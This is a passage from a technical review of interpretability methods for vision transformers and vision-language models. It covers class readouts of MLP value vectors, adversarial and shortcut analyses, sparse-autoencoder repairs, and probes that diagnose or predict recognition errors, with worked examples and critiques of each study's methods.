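The class profiles $E\,v_m$ turn an irregular pattern of weights into a list of contributions labeled by class. This link is an inference from the two studies' equations. Hu and colleagues cite Vilas and colleagues but never multiply the value vectors by the classifier.

Suppose the last MLP layer adds only two vectors to the CLS token of the impala photograph. At full strength, vector A adds 2 to the "ibex" score and 0.5 to the "impala" score, while vector B adds 0.5 to "ibex" and 2 to "impala". All numbers here are invented.

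| | Weight $z$ | Added to "ibex" | Added to "impala" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Vector B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 1.95 | 1.05 |

The layer adds 0.90 more to "ibex" than to "impala", mainly because of vector A. To find out what is unusual about this image, the analyst needs to compare its weights with the typical weights for impalas that the model classifies correctly. If the typical weights are 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, the layer normally adds 0.50 to "ibex" and 1.25 to "impala", a lead of 0.75 for "impala". The shift towards "ibex" is therefore 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65. The higher weight on A accounts for (0.9 − 0.1) × 1.5 = 1.20 of this shift, and the lower weight on B accounts for (0.6 − 0.3) × 1.5 = 0.45.

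This division helps identify the kind of error. An excess of A means the layer added something wrong, as the account of conjunction errors predicts. If the whole shift came from too little of B, the network might have failed to extract the features of an impala. Even an excess of A isn't enough to establish a conjunction error, because the layer may have responded normally to a distorted representation of the horns from earlier blocks.

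The example also shows what the MLP penalty does. Leaving out normalisation, the gradient for the last layer's update to the CLS token is

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_m} = p_k\Big(e_k\cdot v_m - \sum_c p_c\,e_c\cdot v_m\Big)$$

with $e_c$ for the row of $E$ that belongs to class $c$. The penalty thus already depends on the class profile of each value vector, although the study never prints the names. If "ibex" and "impala" are the only classes and the totals above are their scores, "impala" has a probability of 0.29. The gradient is −0.31 for vector A and +0.31 for vector B. After the maximum with zero, $\hat{z}$ is 0 for A and about 0.09 for B, so the penalty ignores the vector that put "ibex" ahead.

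The decomposition simplifies the model, so the analyst should apply the final layer normalisation to each value vector, as in direct logit attribution, and list the layer's output bias as a separate entry. If the model averages its patch tokens, the analyst also has to average the contributions.

A more serious limit is that the names are less reliable for earlier layers, because later blocks can amplify, reverse or fail to use what those layers add. The names are reliable for the last MLP layer's updates to the CLS token, where Hu and colleagues apply their penalty by default. But *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that the final CLS token combines contributions from many layers and doesn't come mainly from the last MLP layer, so those updates supply only part of the answer.

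No published study seems to have tested this combination directly. Vilas and colleagues found that the most active value vectors in late MLP layers promoted the correct class less often in misclassified images, but that leaves open what the vectors promoted instead. A direct test would take these steps:

1. Collect misclassified images with checked labels, and store the CLS token's MLP weights in the last block.
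2. Subtract the average weights from correctly classified images of the same class.
3. Multiply each difference by $(e_w - e_r)\cdot v_m$, where $w$ is the wrong class and $r$ the right one, and rank the value vectors by the result.
4. Set the weights of the top few vectors to their averages over images of *all* classes, and count how many answers become correct. Averages from the correct class would insert the answer.
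5. Repeat with equally many random vectors whose removal changes the token by a similar amount, and with correctly classified images.

If the selected vectors correct far more errors than the random ones and break few correct answers, the errors depend on the named contributions. A probe on the patch tokens one block earlier could then test whether the correct class was available to the CLS token. This would distinguish errors in combining features from failures to extract them.

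## Adversarial images and shortcut features

An accurate readout can still mislead, because the hidden state itself may carry the wrong meaning. This happens with adversarial images, whose pixels someone has changed slightly to alter a model's output. The picture looks the same to a person, but the late hidden states represent something else. It also happens with shortcuts, where the hidden states represent a cue that really is in the picture, such as graffiti, but the model uses that cue as evidence for a class the cue doesn't define.

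### How a disturbance grows with depth

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) compared clean and attacked versions of 500 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 100 classes. They used a base-size ViT with 12 layers. Each attack was meant to make the image's last CLS token match that of a randomly chosen target image.

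The CLS tokens of the clean and attacked versions had a high cosine similarity in layers 0 to 2. This similarity fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the similarity to the target image rose.

Both ends of this curve were inevitable. Early CLS tokens are still close to their shared starting value, so they are similar even for unrelated photographs. At the other end, the attack was designed to reach the target. The patch tokens are better evidence about the early layers, where 80% to 100% of them had a similarity between 0.8 and 1.0 with their clean counterparts.

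In the late layers, the attention updates differed strongly between the two versions of the image, but the hidden states stayed more alike. This is consistent with each hidden state being a running sum that still contains what earlier blocks added. A readout of late patch tokens might therefore still detect the original animal after the CLS token has shifted to another class.

Islam and colleagues infer that the decisive changes are already present in the early layers. In one sense this must be true, since the clean and adversarial images differ only in their pixels. But it doesn't show which layers turn a small difference into a new answer. An analyst could test this by replacing one layer's update at a time with its value from the clean image and measuring how much of the correct class score returns.

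The team tried a related intervention as a defence. They identified neurons that were important for attacked images but not for clean ones, and reduced their activations to a tenth. The defended model reached 77.8% accuracy on attacked images without retraining. This suggests that the selected neurons carry much of the disturbance, though confirming this would require comparing the result with the effect of reducing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

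### Giving one image the representation of another

In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), Shams, Islam and colleagues measured how far a medical image's representation can move when the change to each pixel is limited. They altered each image so that its representation approached that of a target image.

The first of the two models, MIL-VT, classified photographs of the retina. It sorted those in the APTOS2019 dataset into five grades of diabetic eye disease and labelled those in RFMiD2020 as healthy or diseased. The second, MedViT-L, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, classified images of blood cells and skin lesions.

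| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Altered images given the target's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 (retina) | 81.3% | 5.5% | 75.4% |
| RFMiD2020 (retina) | 87.2% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| bloodMNIST (blood cells) | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% |
| dermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% |

For the retina images, the table shows results for matching the CLS token under the looser of two limits on pixel changes. The other limit, five times stricter, gave almost the same results.

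The altered images looked nearly unchanged. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered APTOS2019 images scored 0.972 against their originals and 0.764 against their targets. But their representations in the model were closer to those of the targets, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target and 0.34 to the original.

The success rates in the last column are close to the highest possible. A perfect copy of the target's representation would receive whatever label the model gives the target, and the model labels only 81.3% of APTOS2019 images correctly. For skin lesions, accuracy and success rate add up to 125%, which would be impossible if every target had a different label from its original. At least a quarter of those pairs must have shared a label, so the fall in accuracy to 51.5% understates the effect on the other pairs.

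The representations track the diagnosis on unaltered images, where they support accuracies of 74% to 91%, but not on images designed to break that connection. Shams and colleagues' conclusion that the representations are not semantically meaningful is therefore too strong.

The result still limits what any readout can establish, because a readout computes its answer from the hidden state alone. If two images have the same hidden state, a classifier readout, a probe and a sparse autoencoder will each give the same result for both. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) makes the same point about everything downstream of a representation. If tiny changes give a photograph of an impala the CLS token of an ibex, a readout of "ibex" correctly describes what the model represents, even though the picture shows an impala.

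In practice the match is rarely exact. At a similarity of 0.84, a trained probe might still separate altered images from real examples of the target class, because probes can detect differences that the model's classifier ignores. Matching the CLS token also leaves the patch tokens and the earlier blocks free to differ. None of this shows that ordinary mistakes arise in the same way, since an unmodified impala photograph might lead to an ibex-like state for simpler reasons, such as an unusual viewing angle.

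### Probes and sparse features on attacked images

Concept probes can show which properties change along with the answer. In one example, an attack makes a CLIP-based classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables label a photograph of a lemon as "tomato". In the last layer, a probe for oval shapes gradually loses its signal and a probe for spheres gains one. The sphere probe's signal doesn't change in layers 0 and 6. If the target is "banana" instead, the signal of the probe for yellow stays the same in early, middle and late layers, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

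These observations come from a few images, and two problems make them hard to interpret. Probes detect spheres less well in early layers even without an attack, so a steady reading there may only mean the probe is insensitive. And since tomatoes are round and lemons are oval, the sphere probe in the last layer may have learned to detect tomatoes. Testing it on a round fruit absent from its training data would help show whether it detects spheres or tomatoes.

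A sudden disagreement between probes on early and late layers could serve as a warning of an attack. This would work only for properties that can be read from early layers, such as colours. Probe readings also change with depth in normal images, so the threshold for a warning would need to be set using normal images.

Sparse features can be harder to interpret here than probes. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that receives images through a CLIP encoder. It found that directions in the model's hidden states worked well for ImageNet classes but were an unnatural way to describe attacks on images.

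Superposition offers an explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes, from experiments on toy models and a ResNet18, that attacks change many features that have nothing to do with the target except that they share coordinates with it. The earlier two-coordinate example, with stripes along (1, 0), fur along (−0.5, 0.87) and grass along (−0.5, −0.87), shows how this can work. Lowering fur and grass by 1 each changes the hidden state by

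$$-(-0.5,\ 0.87) - (-0.5,\ -0.87) = (1,\ 0)$$

which is exactly the same as adding stripes at strength 1. An analyst who described this change as less fur and less grass would miss why the model now answers "zebra". With thousands of features, the list of small changes could be long and its names mostly irrelevant.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the argument to vision transformers. It concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, so a successful attack doesn't prove that superposition caused the vulnerability.

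The readout can also be vulnerable to attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) altered texts to change a sparse autoencoder's features, while linear probes showed that the language model's hidden states still largely preserved the concept. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap in features by about 30%. If vision models behave similarly, a changed list of features doesn't prove that the model's representation of the image has changed. The analyst should check whether the model's output or the result of an independent probe changed too.

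### Fine-tuning on damaged images

Training on altered images can change how early the right class appears. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* tested this on a ViT-B/16. Despite its title, the paper used blurred or noisy images, not adversarial attacks. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of the model on 10,000 photographs each, one copy for each of three strengths of blur and three of noise.

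On strongly blurred photographs, the fine-tuned models ranked the correct class first at an earlier layer, on average, than the original model did. The effect was smaller for noisy ones. The averages include only images for which the correct class came first in some layer, but this selection probably didn't create the effect. The fine-tuned models recognise more images, and the additional ones are presumably difficult, so including them should push the average to a later layer.

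The improvement was specific to the kind of damage used in training. Training on blur hardly changed accuracy on noisy images, and vice versa. Accuracy on undamaged photographs also stayed about the same. An earlier correct reading therefore shows that the model has adapted to blur, not that its representations are more robust in general.

The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last layer of the original model and of the model fine-tuned on the strongest blur. For each model, they compared the features of each patch before and after blurring. The similarities had almost the same distribution in the two models, so the researchers suggested that fine-tuning had not fundamentally changed the representations. But this test measures how much blur changes the features without identifying them. It also compares patches, while the model classifies from the CLS token.

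*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* reports that the class attention maps of models trained on real attacks pick out meaningful parts of objects. This is evidence about where the models attend, but finding the depth at which the right class appears would require a separate measurement.

### Finding and suppressing a shortcut

A feature that responds to the graffiti on a freight car may be working as its name suggests, even if the model wrongly uses it to answer "freight car". Sparse features make it possible to test for such a shortcut and sometimes to correct it:

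1. **Find the features that drive the class.** Take images that contain the suspected cue and rank the features by their effect on the class score. If the images have labels for the cue, compare each feature's mean activation with and without it.
2. **Judge which features don't belong.** Wheels are part of a freight car and graffiti is not.
3. **Suppress those features** by setting them to zero or to their median. Choose the number of features and the strength on validation images.
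4. **Measure accuracy in separate groups** of test images, including those where the cue is absent or points to the wrong class.
5. **Repeat with other features** that are equally active, as a control.

Step 4 matters because a shortcut often raises average accuracy. Suppose that 95% of the ibexes in a test set stand on rocks and 95% of the impalas stand on grass. A model that used only the ground to classify the animals would be right on 95% of the images but wrong on every impala on rocks. Researchers therefore report the accuracy of the worst group along with the average.

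### Graffiti on freight cars

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applied most of this procedure to seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had linked to shortcuts. For each class, the researchers built a circuit from one image that contained the shortcut cue. In the circuit for "freight car", three features in layer 9, which people labelled graffiti, container and wheel, fed the class feature in layer 10. The researchers then removed the graffiti feature and the features for the other classes' cues.

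They measured success by AUC, averaged over the classes. For each class, AUC is the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher class score than a random image with only the cue, such as a photo of a wall with graffiti.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| Shortcut features removed | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

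Removing the features cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.6% to 9.6%. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all training images of a class, did only slightly better, so a feature identified from a single image was useful for other images of the same class.

The small drop in overall accuracy could hide a large drop on the seven classes, which make up only 350 of the 50,000 validation images. A loss of 0.1 percentage points is 50 images, and if all of them belonged to these classes, accuracy on these classes would have dropped by 14 points. Accuracy on freight cars with and without graffiti would show whether the repair caused such a drop. The comparison also lacks a row for equally active features unrelated to the cue.

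The researchers also had the advantage of knowing in advance that these classes had shortcuts. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has to recognise it among the features, which is easy for graffiti but much harder for a faint texture, a camera artefact or a medical sign that only specialists know. A cue that no feature represents separately won't appear in the list.

### Accuracy by group in CLIP

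*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) did report group accuracies. It used a CLIP ViT-B/32 and autoencoders with 49,152 features for each layer. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify people as male or female, and the misleading cue was blond hair. On Waterbirds, the cue was again the background.

They selected features that were more active on images with the cue than on images without it, and set them to zero in one layer at a time. In one version, they chose the threshold that was best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed version, they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups.

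| Images | Worst group, original | Worst group, standard version | Worst group, relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

The gains in the standard version are very small. The percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images on CelebA and 642 on Waterbirds, so the number of correct answers rose from 140 to 146 on CelebA and from 144 to 158 on Waterbirds. Suppressing single neurons instead of features gave at most 142 correct answers on CelebA and no improvement on Waterbirds. Since the table shows the best of 12 layers, a difference of a few images could be chance. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers and local cues such as hair in later layers, but the differences here are too small to support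 that.

The relaxed version did better, but its 36.6% accuracy at telling two kinds of bird apart is worse than chance, so the model still relied heavily on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues improved accuracy on Waterbirds more by removing attention heads, though they started from a much more accurate model.

Joseph and colleagues had more success with misleading words. They wrote wrong labels, such as "tiger", onto photographs and looked for features in the last layer that became more active. Suppressing 495 features raised accuracy on three test sets of this kind from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. The influence of written words may be easier to remove than that of backgrounds because recognising objects rarely depends on reading.

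*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) found that suppressing a spurious cue beyond a certain strength lowers worst-group accuracy again, because a different group becomes the worst one. The model had relied on the cue to classify that group's images correctly. An analyst should therefore check every group's accuracy at several suppression strengths.

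### Editing the classifier with SALVE

The methods so far change hidden states while the model runs. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses sparse features to edit the model's weights permanently. For a ViT-B/16, Flovik trained an autoencoder on the last CLS token and then changed the final classifier:

$$E'_{ij} = E_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the weight of coordinate $j$ for class $i$, $c_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the chosen feature's direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The edit shrinks weights more for coordinates that the feature uses more.

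Suppose the CLS token is (2, 1), the classifier weights are (3, 1) for "church" and (0, 3) for "golf ball", and a church feature has direction (0.9, 0.1).

| Strength $\alpha$ | "Church" score | "Golf ball" score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.70 |

The answer changes at a strength of about 0.77, but the "church" score reaches zero only at 10. Flovik uses the strength at which the score reaches zero to measure how much a class depends on the feature. A linear estimate of that strength would give 7/5.5 = 1.27 here, which is far too low. The same estimate was reasonable for a ResNet-18 but mostly invalid for the ViT, which also showed a larger gap between the strength that changes the answer and the strength that brings the score to zero.

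Flovik fine-tuned the ViT on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other classes largely unaffected. The same worked for the other nine classes. This shows precise control, but it disables a class rather than repairing a shortcut. The edit is also less specific than described, because shrinking a coordinate's weights for every class has the same effect as shrinking that coordinate in the CLS token, which also weakens any other feature that uses it.

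In an experiment on the ResNet-18, one feature responded both to church towers and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, hardly affected churches and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. The tower shape is real evidence for a column-shaped pump, but the same feature could mislead the model about a pump beside a tower. Suppressing the feature removes both effects, and keeping only the useful one would require splitting the feature more finely.

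Two further results on the ResNet-18 show that a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature has been labeled correctly. Flovik trained ten autoencoders from different starting points. The autoencoders learned different features, yet suppressing the main feature for a class had almost the same effect each time. An editing method that uses only the activations from one image of a church, and no sparse features, also reduced accuracy on churches to near zero.

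The freight-car repair has the same gap. Its success shows that the removed feature influenced the answer, but the feature could respond to any bright paint on metal rather than to graffiti specifically. If it does detect graffiti, adding graffiti to photographs of plain freight cars and brick walls should activate it, and painting the cars a bright, even colour should not.

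## Errors in vision-language models: not seen or not used

In an image classifier, the same blocks extract the evidence and turn it into an answer, so it is hard to tell which step failed. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, separate the two steps more clearly because one network processes the image and another produces the answer.

### From patch tokens to words

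In the common design, a vision transformer turns the image into patch tokens. A connector, usually a small network, maps these to vectors of the size the language model uses. The resulting visual tokens enter the language model before the question, and the model predicts its answer from the last text token.

If such a model calls the animal in the impala photograph an ibex, any of its three parts may be at fault. The vision transformer may have lost the shape of the horns. The connector may have dropped that information or put it into a form that the language model can't use. Or the visual tokens may clearly indicate an impala, but the language model attends to the wrong ones or outputs "ibex" because that word often appears with rocky slopes in its training text.

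In most language models, a token can attend only to the tokens before it. The visual tokens come before the question, so their hidden states depend only on the image, even deep inside the language model. An analyst can check whether these states contain the right answer. If they do and the model still answers wrongly, the error arises later. If the answer is missing, the error could come from either the vision transformer or the connector. Telling these apart would require another probe on the patch tokens before the connector, and none of the three studies below includes one.

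### Colours, materials and shapes

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) measured this split in two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It used 6,074 photographs in which people had marked objects and listed their attributes. The models answered questions of the form "What is the color of the traffic light?" by choosing from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

Their probe, VELens, builds on the classifier readout. To test whether the hidden states show that a car is yellow, it works like this:

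1. Take the visual tokens inside the car's marked region, in every layer of the language model.
2. Apply the language model's output matrix to each token, which ranks all the words in its vocabulary.
3. Compute the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" beats 8 of the 10 other colours, the score is 0.8.
4. Average the scores over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
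5. Feed these numbers to a logistic regression, trained on the annotations, that decides whether "yellow" is present.

On LLaVA, the probe reached an AUC of 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for shape. Linear probes on the full hidden states reached 0.93 for colour, 0.94 for material and 0.83 for shape.

A second probe tests for evidence of the object itself. An error counts as encoded but unused if both probes succeed for the correct answer, and as not encoded otherwise. By this rule, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were encoded but unused.

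Some of these hits could be false. If $p$ is the share of errors with a hit and $f$ is the probability of a hit when the evidence is really missing, then the true share of unused evidence is at least

$$\frac{p-f}{1-f}$$

The paper writes this bound in a different but equivalent form. To estimate $f$, the team added noise to the object. With the strongest noise, which destroyed most of the object, the probe still found the correct answer in 10.4% of LLaVA's errors. For the bound, they used weaker noise that left the object recognisable to a person. This choice is cautious because any real evidence that remains raises $f$ and lowers the bound. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, which imply that $f$ was about 31% and 23%, respectively.

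Noise may not imitate natural errors well, though. If a model calls a red light orange, its visual tokens may rank both words high, and the probe for "red" could succeed even if the tokens don't show which colour is correct. The conclusion that most errors come from unused evidence would hold with a false-hit rate of up to 69% for LLaVA, but only up to 40% for Qwen. A direct check would run the same probe for the model's wrong answer, much like the second-choice baseline for corrections by earlier layers. If the probe succeeds for "orange" about as often as for "red", a hit for "red" is weak evidence that the tokens identify the correct colour.

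Veikherman and colleagues also tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing the attention from every text token to the object's visual tokens in all layers. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with a hit and 12% of those without one. The difference supports the diagnosis, although errors with a hit may involve clearer images that are easier to correct. The probe also seems to have missed some usable evidence, since some errors without a hit were corrected. Three quarters of the errors with a hit remained, so directing attention to the object is often not enough to correct an error, even when the evidence is classed as "unused". In some of these cases, the model may have used the evidence but given more weight to something else.

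### Yes-or-no questions

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) read the last text token instead of the visual tokens. The language model has already combined the image with the question at that position, so a correct reading shows that an answer has formed there, not just that the image tokens support it.

The study examines 200 errors from each of three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The questions come from POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in the picture. In the version used, the absent objects are ones that often occur with the objects shown. Zhang applied each model's output matrix to the last token's hidden state in a range of middle layers and counted a hit if the correct answer was the top word in at least one of those layers.

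Each error then falls into one of three classes. An error is a "prior override" if the wrong answer is the one the model generally favours. Any other error is "encoded but disconnected" if there was a hit, and a "perception failure" if there wasn't.

| Model | Favoured answer | Errors with a hit | Prior override | Encoded but disconnected | Perception failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 74.5% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
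| Qwen2.5-VL | no | 91.0% | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| InternVL3 | no | 68.5% | 42% | 8% | 50% |

The table is partly inconsistent. An error with a hit can't be a perception failure, so the other two classes together should be at least as large as the share of errors with a hit, but for InternVL3 they add up to only 50%. In another run of the same study, 28% of InternVL3's errors were encoded but disconnected, rather than 8%, and the sizes of Qwen's two smaller classes were swapped. Zhang attributes such differences to the range of layers, which varied between runs.

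The larger problem is the lack of a baseline for chance hits. All 148 of LLaVA's wrong "no" answers had a hit, but only about one of its 52 wrong "yes" answers did. A readout that returned "yes" for every picture would produce almost the same numbers, so LLaVA's middle layers may favour "yes" whatever the image shows. Reading the same layers when LLaVA correctly answers "no" would test this.

A constant preference for "yes" could also explain why the repair worked on LLaVA. When Zhang added the scores from layer 12 to the final scores, 122 of 142 disconnected errors became correct, but none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers did. Pushing every answer towards "yes" would have the same effect, but it would also make correct "no" answers wrong. Zhang doesn't claim that the repair improves overall accuracy.

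Zhang also used activation patching to test whether the answer encoded in the middle layers affects the output. Copying a hidden state from a correctly answered question corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen, and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer is not causally active, but the design made the lack of corrections almost inevitable, because the source question always had the opposite correct answer. When the model wrongly answered "no", for example, the source's correct answer was also "no", so the copied state supported the mistake. A source with the same correct answer would have tested the claim.

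One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception. In a repeat of the experiment, copying its output corrected 16 of 50 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 7. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model at a sensitive point.

### Questions that also need a fact

Some questions require information that isn't in the picture. To answer "What area is this insect native to?", a model has to recognise the insect and have learned where it lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated these steps in Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 2,116 questions about species and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, after removing all questions that any of the models answered correctly from a blank white image.

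They assigned the classes by asking follow-up questions, without reading hidden states. For a photograph of a pale tussock moth, they asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, then whether it was each of three other insects. The model had to answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other three. A model that always answers "yes" fails this test, and one that answers at random passes only one time in 16, so this study has the clearest protection of the three against chance hits.

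If the model recognised the moth but got the original question wrong, the team asked again with the moth's name in the question. A correct answer this time meant that the model had the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture (an "unrecallable fact"). A second wrong answer counted as an "unknown fact". The ranges below are across the four models and show shares of *all* questions, not of errors.

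| Outcome | Species | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Correct answer | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

Gemma did best on the second set of questions, answering 34.9% correctly. Unknown facts account for about 57% of its errors, so better use of the image would not fix most errors on such questions.

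The recognition test may not show that a model can distinguish similar species, because the three wrong names are random members of the same broad group. A model might confirm "impala" after ruling out a bear, a bat and a whale, even if it can't tell an impala from an ibex. If it then answers correctly when the question names the impala, the error counts as an unrecallable fact, although the model never identified the animal precisely. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that recognition may be too coarse for the question that follows. Repeating the question also gives the model a second chance. Rewording it without adding the name would show how many errors disappear for that reason alone.

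### One model in all three studies

Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in all three studies, so differences between models can't be the main reason why the shares disagree.

| Study | What it examines | Protection against chance hits | Result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veikherman and colleagues | Visual tokens | Noise on the object | 70% of errors encoded but unused |
| Zhang | Last text token | None | 91% of errors with a hit, 9% encoded but disconnected |
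| Vo and colleagues | Answers to follow-up questions | Three wrong names | Between 13% and 21% of all questions are unrecallable facts |

The order of the rules explains the gap between 91% and 9%. Zhang first assigns every error in the favoured direction to prior override, whether or not it had a hit, so most of Qwen's errors with hits are never classed as "disconnected". Veikherman and colleagues have no class for favoured answers. If a model answers "green" because traffic lights in its training text are often green, but the visual tokens show red, Veikherman and colleagues would count the error as unused evidence.

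The kind of question also matters. A car's colour is usually visible in every patch of the car, so the evidence is likely to survive in some visual tokens, but a moth's habitat isn't visible in any patch. A readout is also more likely to succeed by luck when there are few possible answers, and POPE has only two. Zhang counted a hit in any of 12 to 21 layers, depending on the model, which further raises the chance of a lucky success.

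The categories therefore can't be matched by name. "Not encoded" means that a trained probe found no sign of the answer in the visual tokens, "perception failure" means that the right word never ranked first in the middle layers, and "entity not recognised" means that the model failed at least one of four questions. A model could fail the recognition test even if its visual tokens distinguish the species perfectly. Comparing the methods would require applying them all to the same errors, for example by running VELens on the POPE images. All the models are small and open, so the share of errors in each category may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

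### Predicting errors with sparse features

Other researchers use hidden states to predict whether an answer will be wrong, without first deciding what kind of error it is. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) does this for CLIP and SigLIP as image classifiers, so no language model is involved.

They trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the second-to-last layer of the image network. For each image, they averaged the features over all tokens and kept the 300 strongest. A small network then used these to predict one of four outcomes: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary image, an error on a corrupted image, or an error on an adversarial one. Finally, they trained the autoencoder and the small network together, so that the features became more useful for predicting errors.

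For CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet, the method separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.814. The best competing method reached 0.776, and the same approach without a sparse autoencoder reached 0.646. Ma and colleagues did not compare their method with CLIP's own class probabilities, so it isn't known whether the features predict errors better than those probabilities do. The test also included corrupted and attacked images, so some of the score may come from detecting that an image was altered.

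To find out what changes when CLIP fails, the team listed the 1,000 features most often active in each group of images. They called a feature class-specific if the ten images that activated it most came from few classes, and ambiguous if those images came from many.

| Images | Class-specific features | Ambiguous features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 703 | 297 |
| Errors on ordinary images | 586 | 414 |
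| Errors on corrupted images | 616 | 384 |
| Errors on adversarial images | 627 | 373 |

Ambiguous features often responded to a shared style rather than a shared object. In corrupted photographs of triumphal arches that CLIP misclassified, for example, a feature for the underside of an arch dropped off the list, and a feature without a clear subject joined it.

This pattern plausibly reflects weak evidence, but it doesn't explain individual errors, because the count ignores which class a feature belongs to. In the impala photograph, an active "ibex" feature would count as class-specific just as an "impala" feature would, even though it supports the wrong answer. The groups also contain different images, and difficult classes are presumably more common among the errors. Comparing right and wrong answers within each class would remove that difference in class mix.

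Ma and colleagues also show one case where they corrected an error. CLIP had labelled a corrupted picture of a truck as an automobile, and when they set the "automobile" features to zero, its answer changed to "truck". They give no success rate for this kind of repair.

### Abstaining from doubtful answers

A reliable error predictor would let a model decline to answer. This matters when models read text in images, because confusing 50 with 60 on a speed sign could cause an accident. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained probes for this purpose on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, using three datasets of images with text and one of videos.

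In their best version, a small neural network for each layer takes the average hidden state of the answer's tokens and predicts whether the answer is correct. The five networks that do best on validation data then vote. The main score, abstention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the model rightly answers or rightly abstains.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.669 | 0.660 |
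| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Vote of five hidden-state probes | 0.750 | 0.727 |

The probes beat plain confidence by 7 to 8 percentage points. Their advantage over comparing several answers is large for Qwen but only about one point for Gemma. Always abstaining can also score well. On the videos, it would give Qwen about 0.634, compared with 0.738 for the probes.

The probes' advantage over the agreement method mostly disappeared on new collections. For Gemma, probes trained on one collection and tested on the others averaged between 0.58 and 0.67, below the agreement method in all four cases. For Qwen, probes trained on charts, maps and web pages fell to 0.537. Only probes trained on the most varied collection did better than the agreement method on new data, and only for Qwen. This poor transfer suggests that the probes had not learned a general sign of misreading.

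Vo and colleagues also compared probes with confidence, this time using hidden states from before the model starts answering. The scores are average precision times 100, averaged over their four models.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Probability of the answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the entity | 86.7 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| Whether the answer is correct, given recognition | 62.7 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
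| Whether a missing fact is unrecallable or unknown | 53.5 | 47.9 | 49.8 |

Probes on the hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct far better than the answer's probability did, which was hardly better than guessing. But the probes could barely distinguish a fact the model could not recall from one it did not know. On that task, the best of several other confidence measures scored 52.4, almost as high as the probe.

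A fourth probe reached 97.0 at separating entities the model didn't know from entities it had stopped recognising after the team degraded their pictures. The probe may only detect blur and noise, because the pictures of unknown entities were undamaged.

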